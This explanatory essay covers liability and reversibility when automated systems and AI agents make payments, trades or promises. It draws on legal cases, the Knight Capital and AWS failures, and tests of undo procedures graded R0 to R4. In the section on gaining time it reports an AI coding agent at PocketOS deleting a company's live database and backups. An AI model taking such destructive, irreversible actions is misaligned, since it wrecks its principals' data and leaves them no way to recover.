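A payer can sometimes recover a loss even though the payment stands. In the UK, a bank must usually reimburse a consumer tricked by a fraudster into making a transfer. According to *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), an article by the law firm Freshfields, the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, up to a cap of £85,000. This compensates the consumer, but the banks take on the loss and the fraudster may still have the money.

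A right to reverse a payment also creates a risk for the recipient. *The Next Wave Arrives*, a report for the research group FinRegLab (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), explains that the merchant generally bears the loss when a customer disputes an online card payment. A seller's agent that ships goods as soon as a card payment arrives is therefore taking a step that is hard to undo, while the buyer can still reverse the payment for weeks.

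### Citibank and Revlon

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a judgment by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, describes how a payment went wrong on 11 August 2020, when Citibank's staff meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest.

In Citibank's loan software, the easiest way to pay the interest on Revlon's loan was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were paying it off, and to direct the $894 million of principal to an internal account so that it would stay at the bank. By default, the software sent every payment out of the bank. To keep the principal there, employees had to enter the internal account in three fields, but they filled in only one.

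Citibank required three people to approve the transaction, and all three wrongly believed that one field was enough. The software then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but didn't show the amount. The employee who saw it expected the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "yes". He would probably have stopped if the screen had shown the total of about $902 million. The software could also have compared that total with the interest money Revlon had sent about an hour earlier.

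An employee noticed the discrepancy the next morning, during a routine comparison of the previous day's transactions. Citibank began asking for the money back that afternoon. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million, while ten managers acting for another 126 lenders kept about $500 million. They had a strong reason to keep it. Revlon was in financial trouble and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so a lender who returned $10 million would have got back a claim worth $2 million to $3 million.

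New York law usually requires people to return money they receive by mistake. An exception called discharge for value lets a creditor keep money that pays off a debt, provided the creditor had no notice of the mistake and didn't cause it through misrepresentation. New York's highest court applied this exception to wire transfers in 1991, partly so that recipients could treat them as final.

In 2021 the district court ruled for the lenders. Each had received exactly what Revlon owed it, and the judge found that they had no notice of a mistake. The appeals court disagreed in September 2022. It found enough warning signs to make a prudent person ask questions. For example, the lenders should have had notice of any early repayment, and none had arrived. The court also held that the exception covers only money that the recipient is entitled to at the time, and Revlon's loan wasn't due for another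 three years.

Both rulings concerned the same amount, but the outcome depended on when the loan was due and whether the lenders could have guessed that the payment was a mistake, neither of which appeared on the payment screen. A firm that accidentally pays a supplier's genuine invoice twice has a good claim to the second payment, but the supplier may be able to keep the money if the firm's bank mistakenly pays an invoice that is already due.

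Citibank also benefited when the district judge, soon after it sued, temporarily barred the managers from moving the disputed money. A firm that wins its case against a recipient who has already spent everything may collect nothing. Even with the order, recovery was slow. The court docket, Justia's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, shows that the appeal ruling took formal effect on 19 October 2022, more than two years after the payment.

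Mistakes on this scale are rare but not unique. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), written by a lawyer who researched a brief for the appeal, cites five publicly reported mistaken wires since 2014, each for hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Quoine v B2C2

Citibank had a right to its money but couldn't simply take it back. The cryptocurrency exchange Quoine was able to reverse a set of trades the day after they happened, but the courts held that it had no right to.

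The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) traces the trades to an oversight in April 2017, when Quoine changed some passwords but didn't update the program that placed most of the orders on its exchange. As the remaining orders ran out, the exchange's software began buying the cryptocurrency ether on behalf of two customers at whatever price was available. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its own software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each when it lacked market data, about 250 times the going rate of 0.04.

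The two sides' software completed 13 trades, in which B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the going rate it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades and reversed the entries, which was easy because it controlled the customers' accounts on its exchange.

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine claimed it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", based on a separate risk statement on its website. The trial judge found that this statement wasn't part of the contract, and the appeal court agreed that no term gave Quoine the right to cancel.

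Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price. To succeed, it had to show that the seller knew of the mistake. Nobody on either side knew the trades were happening, so the court considered what B2C2's programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had included the price of 10 bitcoin to keep the program running when it lacked data, and he saw no real possibility that anyone would trade at it. He therefore hadn't set out to exploit a mistake, and the trades were binding. Four judges formed the majority, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

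Quoine's reversal was also hard to undo. Bitcoin had become much more expensive by the time of the trial judgment, so the judge refused to make Quoine hand over the coins because this would have caused it substantial hardship. The judge left damages to be decided later.

Before a firm grades an action as reversible, it should therefore check that it has the right to reverse it as well as the ability. It can often secure that right in advance. For example, two trading firms could agree that either may cancel a trade within an hour if the price was more than 20% away from the market price. The appeal court noted that the parties in this case had chosen not to bargain for any right to review their trades.

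It is less clear how the court's reasoning would apply to today's AI agents. B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, so it made sense to ask what its programmer had in mind. An agent built on a language model might offer a price that no programmer ever considered. The legal article *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law on Unilateral Mistakes in Singapore* is about this harder case.

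### Moffatt v Air Canada

A firm can also incur a liability without sending money or agreeing to a trade. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, the airline didn't allow applications after travel, according to a page on its website that the chatbot's answer linked to.

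Moffatt booked the outward flight the same day and the return flight a few days later. He paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for both. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund. Moffatt took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. The flights would have cost $979.48 at the reduced fares, so the tribunal awarded $650.88, the difference from the price paid. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

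The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information and causing them a loss when they reasonably rely on it. It didn't find that the chatbot had made a contract, so a firm can't avoid this kind of liability just by denying its agent the authority to make contracts.

The decision has limited weight as a precedent. In a message to a mailing list for lawyers, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also failed to provide the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so a company that prepared its case more carefully might do better.

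The case still shows how a promise becomes hard to undo. If the airline had corrected the chatbot's answer before Moffatt booked, it would have owed nothing. After the booking, it could correct the chatbot for future customers, but Moffatt had already spent the money. The sum was small because only one customer claimed. If a chatbot gave the same wrong answer to 1,000 customers and each lost $650.88, the firm could owe $650,880, even though no single conversation would look expensive.

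### When software can bind a firm

In the US, the basic rules for contracts made by software come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Every state except New York, which has its own law, has adopted a version of it. The act defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to electronic records without human review. This is broad enough to cover a simple ordering program or a modern AI agent.

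Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. If a firm's electronic purchasing agent accepts a quote for 500 chairs, the firm can't escape the contract merely because no employee saw the quote. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms and whether the contract can be set aside for another reason.

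Section 10 lets people correct some errors. Suppose a customer orders from a shop's electronic agent and types 100 instead of 10. She can avoid the order if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also notify the shop promptly after learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return anything she received, and not have benefited from the goods. A shop can remove this right by adding a page that asks her to confirm the quantity, but not by putting a waiver in its terms.

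This rule applies to an error that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so it doesn't help a firm whose own agent makes the mistake. If the purchasing agent was supposed to order 50 chairs and ordered the wrong number, the firm has to rely on the seller's cancellation policy or on the general law of mistake. It is also uncertain whether the rule protects a consumer whose personal AI agent types the wrong number, because the consumer didn't personally make the error.

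Another part of section 10 is more useful to firms. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. For example, a buyer and a supplier could agree that their agents will repeat each order's quantity and price before it takes effect. If the buyer's agent does this but the supplier's agent doesn't, and so misses an error, the buyer can avoid the error's effect.

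### Who bears the loss when an AI agent pays

In the most recent analyses, neither UK nor US law had clearly settled who is liable when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. Freshfields called this a central question in May 2026 and found no guidance on it. UK and EU payment rules require strong customer authentication, which usually means that a person enters a code or uses a fingerprint. None of these rules explicitly provides for an agent doing this. Freshfields suggested, by analogy with the UK's reimbursement scheme for fraud, that regulators might make banks bear much of the loss. In the meantime, it advises banks to consider sharing the risk with agent developers by contract.

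In the US, two federal laws limit what consumers lose from unauthorized card payments and electronic transfers. Quick and colleagues explain that these laws generally don't cover payments made by someone the consumer has authorized. Many of their interviewees thought that an AI agent that makes a mistaken purchase should count as an authorized person. The consumer would then initially bear the loss and have to claim against the agent's supplier, who may have disclaimed liability in the software licence. The exclusion wouldn't apply if a criminal hacked the agent, because the consumer didn't authorize the criminal.

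Quick and colleagues report that it was also unclear whether the federal protections for electronic transfers covered payments that agents make in stablecoins or other cryptocurrencies. They add that the stablecoin law Congress passed in 2025 didn't address this.

A firm that uses its own agent to pay suppliers is likely to be worse off than a consumer, because most of these protections don't cover businesses. Until the law is clearer, it is prudent to assume that the firm bears the loss from any payment its agent had the power to make.

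### A large order and a small transfer

The firm can now compare two proposals from a purchasing agent. One is a $50,000 order for custom-made desks, which the firm can cancel without charge for 14 days. If it ordered the desks by mistake and didn't cancel in time, they would be worthless to it. The other is an $800 instant payment to a new supplier. Suppose 2% of each kind of proposal are mistakes, a reliable review costs $8, and the firm recovers on average a quarter of the money it sends by mistake.

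The expected loss from the transfer is 0.02 × $600 = $12, so the review is worthwhile. If employees catch 99.5% of mistaken orders within the 14 days, the expected loss from the desk order is 0.02 × 0.005 × $50,000 = $5, and the firm should skip the review. If the firm instead reviewed only spending above $1,000, it would wrongly skip the review of the transfer and wrongly review the desk order.

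But the right to cancel helps only if employees use it in time. If they catch 95% of mistaken orders, the expected loss from the desks rises to $50, far more than a review costs. The free cancellation period can replace the review only if employees catch at least 99.2% of the mistakes. The amount therefore still matters, because employees must catch mistakes much more reliably when an order is large.

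### Cumulative limits

A limit on each transaction also fails when an agent makes many small payments. Suppose a support agent may refund up to $500 at a time, and it misreads a policy and pays 400 customers $45 each. It has spent $18,000, though each refund was far below the limit. With a cumulative limit of $2,000 a day, the agent would have stopped after 44 refunds totaling $1,980. An employee would then have seen the 44 similar refunds together, and they would have looked much more suspicious than any single refund.

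Some payment companies already offer something similar. Freshfields describes "AI wallets" that a customer fills with money in advance so that an agent can pay without asking each time. The agent can't spend more than the wallet contains, but the customer has to tie up money in it and refill it.

The main drawback of a cumulative limit is that it also stops genuine payments. If a product recall entitles 300 customers to a $45 refund, the agent can pay 44 of them on the first day and the other 256 have to wait. The delay is a minor problem if an employee can raise the limit with one decision, but it could be serious if the recall happens on a Saturday and nobody is working until Monday.

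A firm also has to decide what to count when it sets a spending limit. Ten agents with a daily limit of $2,000 each can together spend $20,000 a day on the same mistake, so they need a shared limit. If employees take three days to notice a problem, a daily limit of $2,000 allows a loss of $6,000. If an agent promises refunds that another system pays a week later, the firm should count each promise on the day the agent makes it.

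Banks' existing fraud alarms may not be a good substitute. Freshfields notes that many fraud systems react to a rapid series of payments because it often means someone has taken over an account. An AI agent can produce the same pattern while doing what its owner wants, so a bank may block legitimate payments or make the alarm less sensitive.

### Delayed settlement

A firm can also have its agent approve payments immediately but hold the money until the next afternoon. This gives employees time to cancel a mistaken payment before the money reaches the recipient, even if the payment system allows no reversal. The delay costs little for ordinary invoices. At 5% annual interest, the $7.8 million that Citibank meant to send would have earned about $1,070 in a day.

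A delay would have helped Citibank only if someone had checked the pending payments. The employee who found the mistake was comparing the bank's records with money that had already moved. If the bank had held the payment overnight but run the same comparison, he might not have noticed the mistake until the money left the next day.

For other payments, a delay can do more harm than the mistakes it prevents. A new supplier may refuse to ship until the money arrives, and a customer who is short of cash may need a refund today. In a trade, the price can change during the delay, so one side may want to cancel a good deal. A firm could pay established suppliers at once and hold only first payments and changes of bank details, though this wouldn't catch a duplicate payment to an established supplier.

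Delayed settlement doesn't help with promises. Moffatt booked the first flight on the day of the chat, six days before applying for the refund. To catch the error in time, Air Canada would have had to check the chatbot's answer before Moffatt read it.

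## Case reports: chain reactions and the time left to correct them

Air Canada's chatbot misled one customer, and the airline owed one refund. But when an automated process keeps making the same mistake, errors accumulate until someone stops it, and other systems may already be acting on them. The repair work then grows while the time left to correct the errors runs out.

### Four kinds of delay

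To correct a faulty process, a firm has to detect the problem, decide what to do, stop the process and repair the effects. Errors accumulate until the process stops, so their number depends on the time the firm takes to detect, decide and stop:

$$N = r \times q \times (t_{detect} + t_{decide} + t_{stop})$$

Here $r$ is the number of actions per minute and $q$ is the share that are wrong. A longer repair time gives existing errors more time to do harm, but it doesn't add new ones.

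Suppose an agent updates customers' orders at 200 actions a minute and gets 2% of them wrong, or four a minute. The firm has 180 errors to correct if it stops the agent after 45 minutes, but only 20 if it stops it after 5. The firm can compare possible improvements by dividing the 45 minutes into steps, for example 30 to detect the problem, 10 to decide what to do and 5 to stop the agent.

| Improvement | Minutes until the agent stops | Errors |
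|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 180 |
| An alarm detects the problem in 2 minutes | 17 | 68 |
| The employee on duty can decide alone, in 1 minute | 36 | 144 |
| A switch stops the agent at once | 40 | 160 |
| All three | 3 | 12 |

Someone also has to find the errors. The agent takes 9,000 actions in 45 minutes. If the log doesn't show which ones are wrong, checking them all at one minute each takes 150 hours. After 5 minutes there are only 1,000 to check, which takes about 17 hours.

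Downstream reactions add to the repair work. If each wrong update also triggers an invoice, an email and a delivery booking, the 180 errors become 720 actions to repair and the 20 errors become 80. At six minutes per action, the repairs take 72 hours in the first case and eight in the second.

Some errors may also become permanent before anyone corrects them. Suppose the firm can cancel a wrong update within 30 minutes, and cancelling all of them at once takes 10 minutes. If the agent runs for 45 minutes, the cancellation finishes at minute 55, too late for the 100 errors made in the first 25 minutes. If the agent runs for only 5 minutes, the firm can still cancel all 20 errors.

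### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its customers' share orders to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The software split each customer's order into smaller ones. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

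In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. When orders with the reused setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders were complete. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

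Knight could have detected the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building in one account. But the account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new trades were coming from. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but hadn't connected that limit to any control that would stop the orders. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians looked for the cause while the software kept trading. Knight therefore seems to have spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do, and a louder alarm at 9:30 might not have saved much time.

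Knight made matters worse when it tried to fix the problem by going back to the previous version, which is often a sensible first response to a faulty update. It removed the new code from the seven servers where that code worked, and Power Peg then started on those servers too, because the previous version contained the fault and customers' orders were still arriving with the setting that activated it.

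Stopping the software didn't undo the trades. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

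The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure. That check would have cost almost nothing compared with the loss, although its absence is easier to spot in hindsight. Knight had received a more general warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight tightened the controls on that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges.

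### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Knight's losses came from a fault in one firm's software, but this collapse apparently happened without any single malfunction. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

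In their account, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived.

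The fall spread from futures to individual shares because traders link the two markets, for example by buying cheap futures and selling the matching shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too sharply, which protected each firm but removed buyers when they were most needed. The only bids then left for some sell orders were stub quotes, placeholder prices as low as a cent that nobody expected to use.

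Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry found the official explanation unconvincing. The dispute is mainly about what started the fall and who made it worse, and has less bearing on what happened when the futures exchange paused trading.

At about 2:45 p.m. in New York, the E-mini fell 12.75 points in roughly half a second, far too fast for a person to step in. Terrence Duffy (2010), executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the exchange, told the Senate that the fall triggered an automatic five-second pause. CME Group also testified that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause and then rallied, while share prices, which had no such pause, kept falling.

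It is plausible that the pause caused the recovery, though one episode can't prove it and CME had an interest in showing that its safeguard worked. When individual firms stopped trading, sellers could still sell to whoever remained. The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together, which gave traders and their programs a few seconds to place new orders before anyone could push the price down further.

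### Who got their trades cancelled

That evening the stock exchanges agreed to cancel share trades priced at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities qualified. Market rules let the exchanges do this even though neither party to a trade could have reversed it alone.

The cancellations helped only people with extreme losses. Someone who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while someone who sold it for $17 did not. According to minutes of a joint meeting of the CFTC and SEC (2010), almost 70% of trades between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. were at a loss compared with the 2:40 price, and many of these were too close to that price to be cancelled. CME Group wrote that it had neither cancelled nor repriced any of that day's futures trades.

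Cancelling a trade can also harm someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader bought the $40 share for $10 and sold it a minute later for $20, making a $10 profit. The exchange cancels her purchase because the price was 75% below the earlier one, but lets her sale stand because that price was only 50% below. She now has to deliver a share she no longer owns, and if she buys one for $40 she loses $20. A shop that cancels every order at a mistaken price can harm a customer in the same way if the customer has already promised the goods to someone else.

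The SEC later banned stub quotes. InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* describes another new rule, which halts trading in certain shares for five minutes if the price moves at least 10% within five minutes. These rules are meant to prevent extreme trades, so that fewer people depend on a cancellation afterwards.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, a more recent chain reaction began at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the times of most steps, so readers can see how long each delay lasted.

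DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services use. To keep its network address up to date, AWS runs several copies of a program that installs lists of server addresses. One copy checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but then ran unusually slowly. By the time it installed its list, another copy had installed a newer one, and the old list replaced it. A clean-up routine then deleted the old list because it was out of date. This left DynamoDB without any address in the affected region, and the automation couldn't repair the address record.

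| Hours and minutes since the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:50 | Engineers identify the address record as the cause |
| 2:37 | They restore the record |
| 4:26 | They limit incoming work and start restarting the software that manages the EC2 servers |
| 5:40 | New virtual computers begin to start again |
| 9:48 | Engineers switch off an automatic safeguard that is removing healthy capacity |
| 14:02 | EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers, works normally |
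| 28:17 | AWS restores the last affected clusters of its Redshift data service |

Engineers repaired the original fault in less than three hours, but EC2 took another eleven and a half hours to return to normal. Its management software needs DynamoDB to check in regularly with every physical server. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to reconnect to a large number of servers at once. Many attempts timed out, and the retries added to the queue. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, so engineers tried several fixes before they limited new requests and restarted parts of the system.

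The recovery then caused another problem. New virtual computers started before their network settings arrived, so automatic health checks sometimes classed working equipment as faulty. The checks repeatedly removed equipment and put it back. The extra load triggered another safeguard, which took more healthy capacity out of service. Connection errors began at 5:30 a.m. Pacific time, monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and engineers switched off the safeguard at 9:36. AWS therefore took 82 minutes to detect this part of the cascade and another 164 minutes to choose and carry out a response.

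The outage affected many other companies. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among them. AWS could restore its own services, but that would not bring back the sales a shop lost when its customers bought elsewhere.

### Mapping what an action sets off

Before launching an agent, a firm can look for chain reactions the agent might start. The firm lists every record the agent can change and every message it can send, then finds the programs and people that react to each. For each reaction, the firm notes how soon it would start, who could stop it and what a repair would involve. The firm then checks what each reaction would trigger, and continues until it finds no more reactions or reaches another company's systems.

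Take the earlier example of an agent that mistakenly sets a product's stock count to zero. Part of the map might look like this:

| Reaction | Starts after | Who can stop it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website delists the product | Seconds | The firm | List it again, though some sales are gone |
| The purchasing system orders 200 more | One hour | The firm, until it sends the order | Ask the supplier to cancel |
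| The shop refunds customers who are waiting for delivery | Overnight | The firm, until it sends the money | Invite them to order again |
| A price comparison site lowers the shop's ranking | Unknown | The comparison site | Unknown |

An employee who notices the error within an hour only has to restore one listing. By the next morning, the firm may also have 200 unwanted items on order and disappointed customers.

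Documentation is unlikely to list every reaction, so the firm can check the map by making the change in a test copy of its systems and recording what happens. It can also look up the last twenty times an employee set a stock count to zero and see what other systems did in the next day or two. The map should also include the repair, because a repair can set off its own reactions, as happened with Knight's attempted fix and the EC2 backlog. Correcting the stock count, for example, might send a "back in stock" email to 3,000 people.

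Even a careful map will miss some dependencies. During its outage, AWS hadn't prepared for two chain reactions among systems it ran itself. A defect prevented some Redshift customers around the world from running queries while a login service in one US region was down. AWS had also designed its customer support site to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond, but the system returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate users.

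A firm knows much less about other companies' systems than about its own. A supplier can change its ordering software without telling its customers, and a comparison site may keep its ranking rules secret. In the flash crash, a trader could know exactly how its own program would react to a falling price without knowing how many other firms' programs would do the same. A test copy doesn't help much here because it doesn't include the other companies' systems.

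The map should therefore mark these reactions as unknown instead of leaving them out. Before an agent sends new prices to twenty retailers, the firm can send them to one and see how its systems respond. It can also ask each retailer for a contact who can pause incoming updates, which may save hours when something goes wrong.

### Ways to gain time

A firm can delay an action so that someone has time to cancel it. In April 2026 an AI coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent did this with a single request to Railway, which hosted the data. Railway's system deleted the main database and then the backups (Tom's Hardware, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, 2026).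 This short chain reaction removed the copies that PocketOS would have used to repair the damage.

Accounts of the damage differ. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Sophia Bekele's *The 9-Second Database Wipe*, a post on a personal website, says that Railway's chief executive restored data from a separate snapshot within an hour and that Railway then added a delay to deletions. With a delay of one day, PocketOS itself could have cancelled the deletion. The outage might still have happened if Railway had taken the database offline immediately, but PocketOS wouldn't have depended on Railway having another copy.

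Staged execution means carrying out a few actions, checking the results and only then continuing. Suppose an agent has 10,000 prices to change and gets 2% wrong. If it changes all of them at once, the firm has about 200 wrong prices. If it changes 100 first and a person checks them, the firm will usually have about two. But the first batch has to be large enough that it is likely to contain an error. A batch of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one, while a batch of 20 has a 33% chance.

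The check also has to come after the agent has done real work. Knight installed its new code in stages over several days, but customers' orders for the new trading program didn't arrive until 1 August, so the earlier stages couldn't show how the eighth server would handle them. If the firm had sent a few live orders through each server and compared them with the resulting trades, it would probably have found the fault quickly. Similarly, waiting an hour between batches of price changes won't reveal an error that customers notice only when they receive their bill.

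A rate limit gives people more time to correct errors without requiring anyone to approve individual actions. If the order-updating agent could take only 20 actions a minute instead of 200, it would make 18 errors in 45 minutes, fewer than the faster agent makes in five minutes, but service would be slower on busy days. A limit can also apply to the total effect of the actions. After the outage, AWS said it was adding a "velocity control" to its load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. The control would cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Knight's $2 million account limit was a suitable cap, but the firm needed software to stop trading when the account reached it.

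### When delay does more harm

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm when a fast reaction would have prevented it. AWS uses automatic failover so that traffic moves away from failed equipment without waiting for an engineer. During the four and a half hours when engineers had switched this safeguard off, a real failure could have lasted longer than usual. The cap AWS chose instead still allows a quick response to small failures and limits the damage from a false alarm.

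A delay can also make an earlier check out of date. AWS's slow program had checked that its list was the newest, but this was no longer true when it installed the list. Waiting for approval can cause the same mistake. If an agent confirms that a hotel has a free room and then waits two hours for approval, someone else may book the room in the meantime. The software should repeat the check immediately before it acts, even if a person has approved the action.

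Suppose a security agent detects someone using stolen passwords to copy 100 customer records a minute. If the agent waits ten minutes for permission to lock the accounts, the thief copies another 1,000. A mistaken lock would keep each affected employee from working for perhaps ten minutes, so the agent should usually act at once.

However, a faulty rule might make the agent lock out all 5,000 employees, including the people who could correct it. The firm could require approval for the agent to lock more than 50 accounts an hour. It should also exempt the emergency accounts that staff need to stop the agent. This limit works well for an attack that uses 30 accounts, but if an attacker has 400, the other 350 stay open until someone approves locking them, so the firm also needs a person on call at night.

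## Controlled tests of undoing an agent's actions

A firm that lets an agent act first and has employees reverse its mistakes needs to know that the reversal works. Knight Capital went back to the previous version of its software during a crisis and found that this made things worse. Researchers can look for such problems in advance by changing a test copy, running the undo procedure and comparing the result with the starting point. Waghmare and Sufi did this for files, databases and browser tabs. They also tested a system that uses an action's class to decide whether an agent must ask for approval.

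### The five classes

Waghmare and Sufi label their five grades R0 to R4 and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The responsible party can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
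| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without a person's authorization |

An action belongs in R1 only if there is a record of the original state, the agent has the authority to restore it, and the change hasn't reached outsiders. Suppose an agent changes a customer's discount from 5% to 50%. If a log contains the old figure and the agent is allowed to edit discounts, it can restore the record exactly. If only the sales director is allowed to edit discounts, recovery needs another person, so the change is R3. If the customer has already received a quote with the new discount, the change isn't R1, because correcting the record doesn't withdraw the quote.

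A firm can sometimes move an action to class R1 by saving a copy first. The system then requires confirmation that the copy exists before the agent acts, and returns the action to its original class if it gets no confirmation. The system doesn't make the copy or check that it is complete. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure. The system treats any tool it doesn't recognize as R4.

### Restoring a file that a colleague has changed

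In the file tests, the researchers saved a copy of a text file before an agent edited it. In some tests, a simulated colleague then edited the same file. The researchers compared three ways to remove the agent's edit. The first restored the whole saved file, and the second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version to work out who changed what.

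| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole file | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | File left for a person to sort out | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's edit lost | File left for a person to sort out | File left for a person to sort out |

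The results were the same for all four versions of the test file, which differed only in their characters and line endings. Restoring the whole file therefore erased the colleague's work in all eight cases that included a later edit.

The same problem appeared in a database. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's action by deleting the table, which also deleted the row. The database now matched its original state, so a test that only compared the database before the agent's action and after the undo would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

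It also appeared in Git, a program that software teams use to store versions of their files. The agent saved a version, and a colleague then saved another. A command that undoes the latest version removed the colleague's version from the project's history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file remained on disk.

The three conditions for R1 don't rule out any of these losses, because the colleague is not an outsider. A firm therefore also needs to check that nobody has done legitimate work on top of the agent's mistake, which becomes more likely the longer the mistake goes unnoticed.

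### Undo procedures that miss something

Waghmare and Sufi had put Git's save action in R1 because Git's documentation gives a command for undoing it. The command worked in an ordinary case but failed when someone was halfway through a merge, which combines two lines of work. It restored the files and the history but not the markers Git keeps during a merge to record what it is combining. Without those markers, Git would save the next version as ordinary work, and the history would not show that anyone had combined the two lines.

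An action can also be easier to undo than its class suggests. The registry assigns class R4 to a tool that changes database rows, because the change takes effect immediately and the database's rollback command can no longer reverse it. But the researchers could restore the old values if they had saved them, even after someone had edited a different row. If someone had edited the same row, their procedure changed nothing, which preserved the later edit.

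A browser tab that an agent closes may contain an employee's half-written letter to a customer. The researchers typed drafts into test pages, closed the tabs and reopened them with the browser's own function.

| Draft in the closed tab | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Full draft | Full draft | Nothing |
| Plain text box, page saves every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
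| Plain text box, page saved only the first edit | Full draft | Full draft | First edit only |
| Editor with formatting, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Anyone who typed the address again instead of reopening the tab lost the unsaved text in all three browsers. The browsers ran under different settings and the researchers controlled them in different ways, so the table doesn't prove that Safari was the cause. It does show that a single class for "close tab" can't be right everywhere. A firm that wants its agent to close tabs freely would have to test the pages and browsers its employees use.

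### How far to trust the labels

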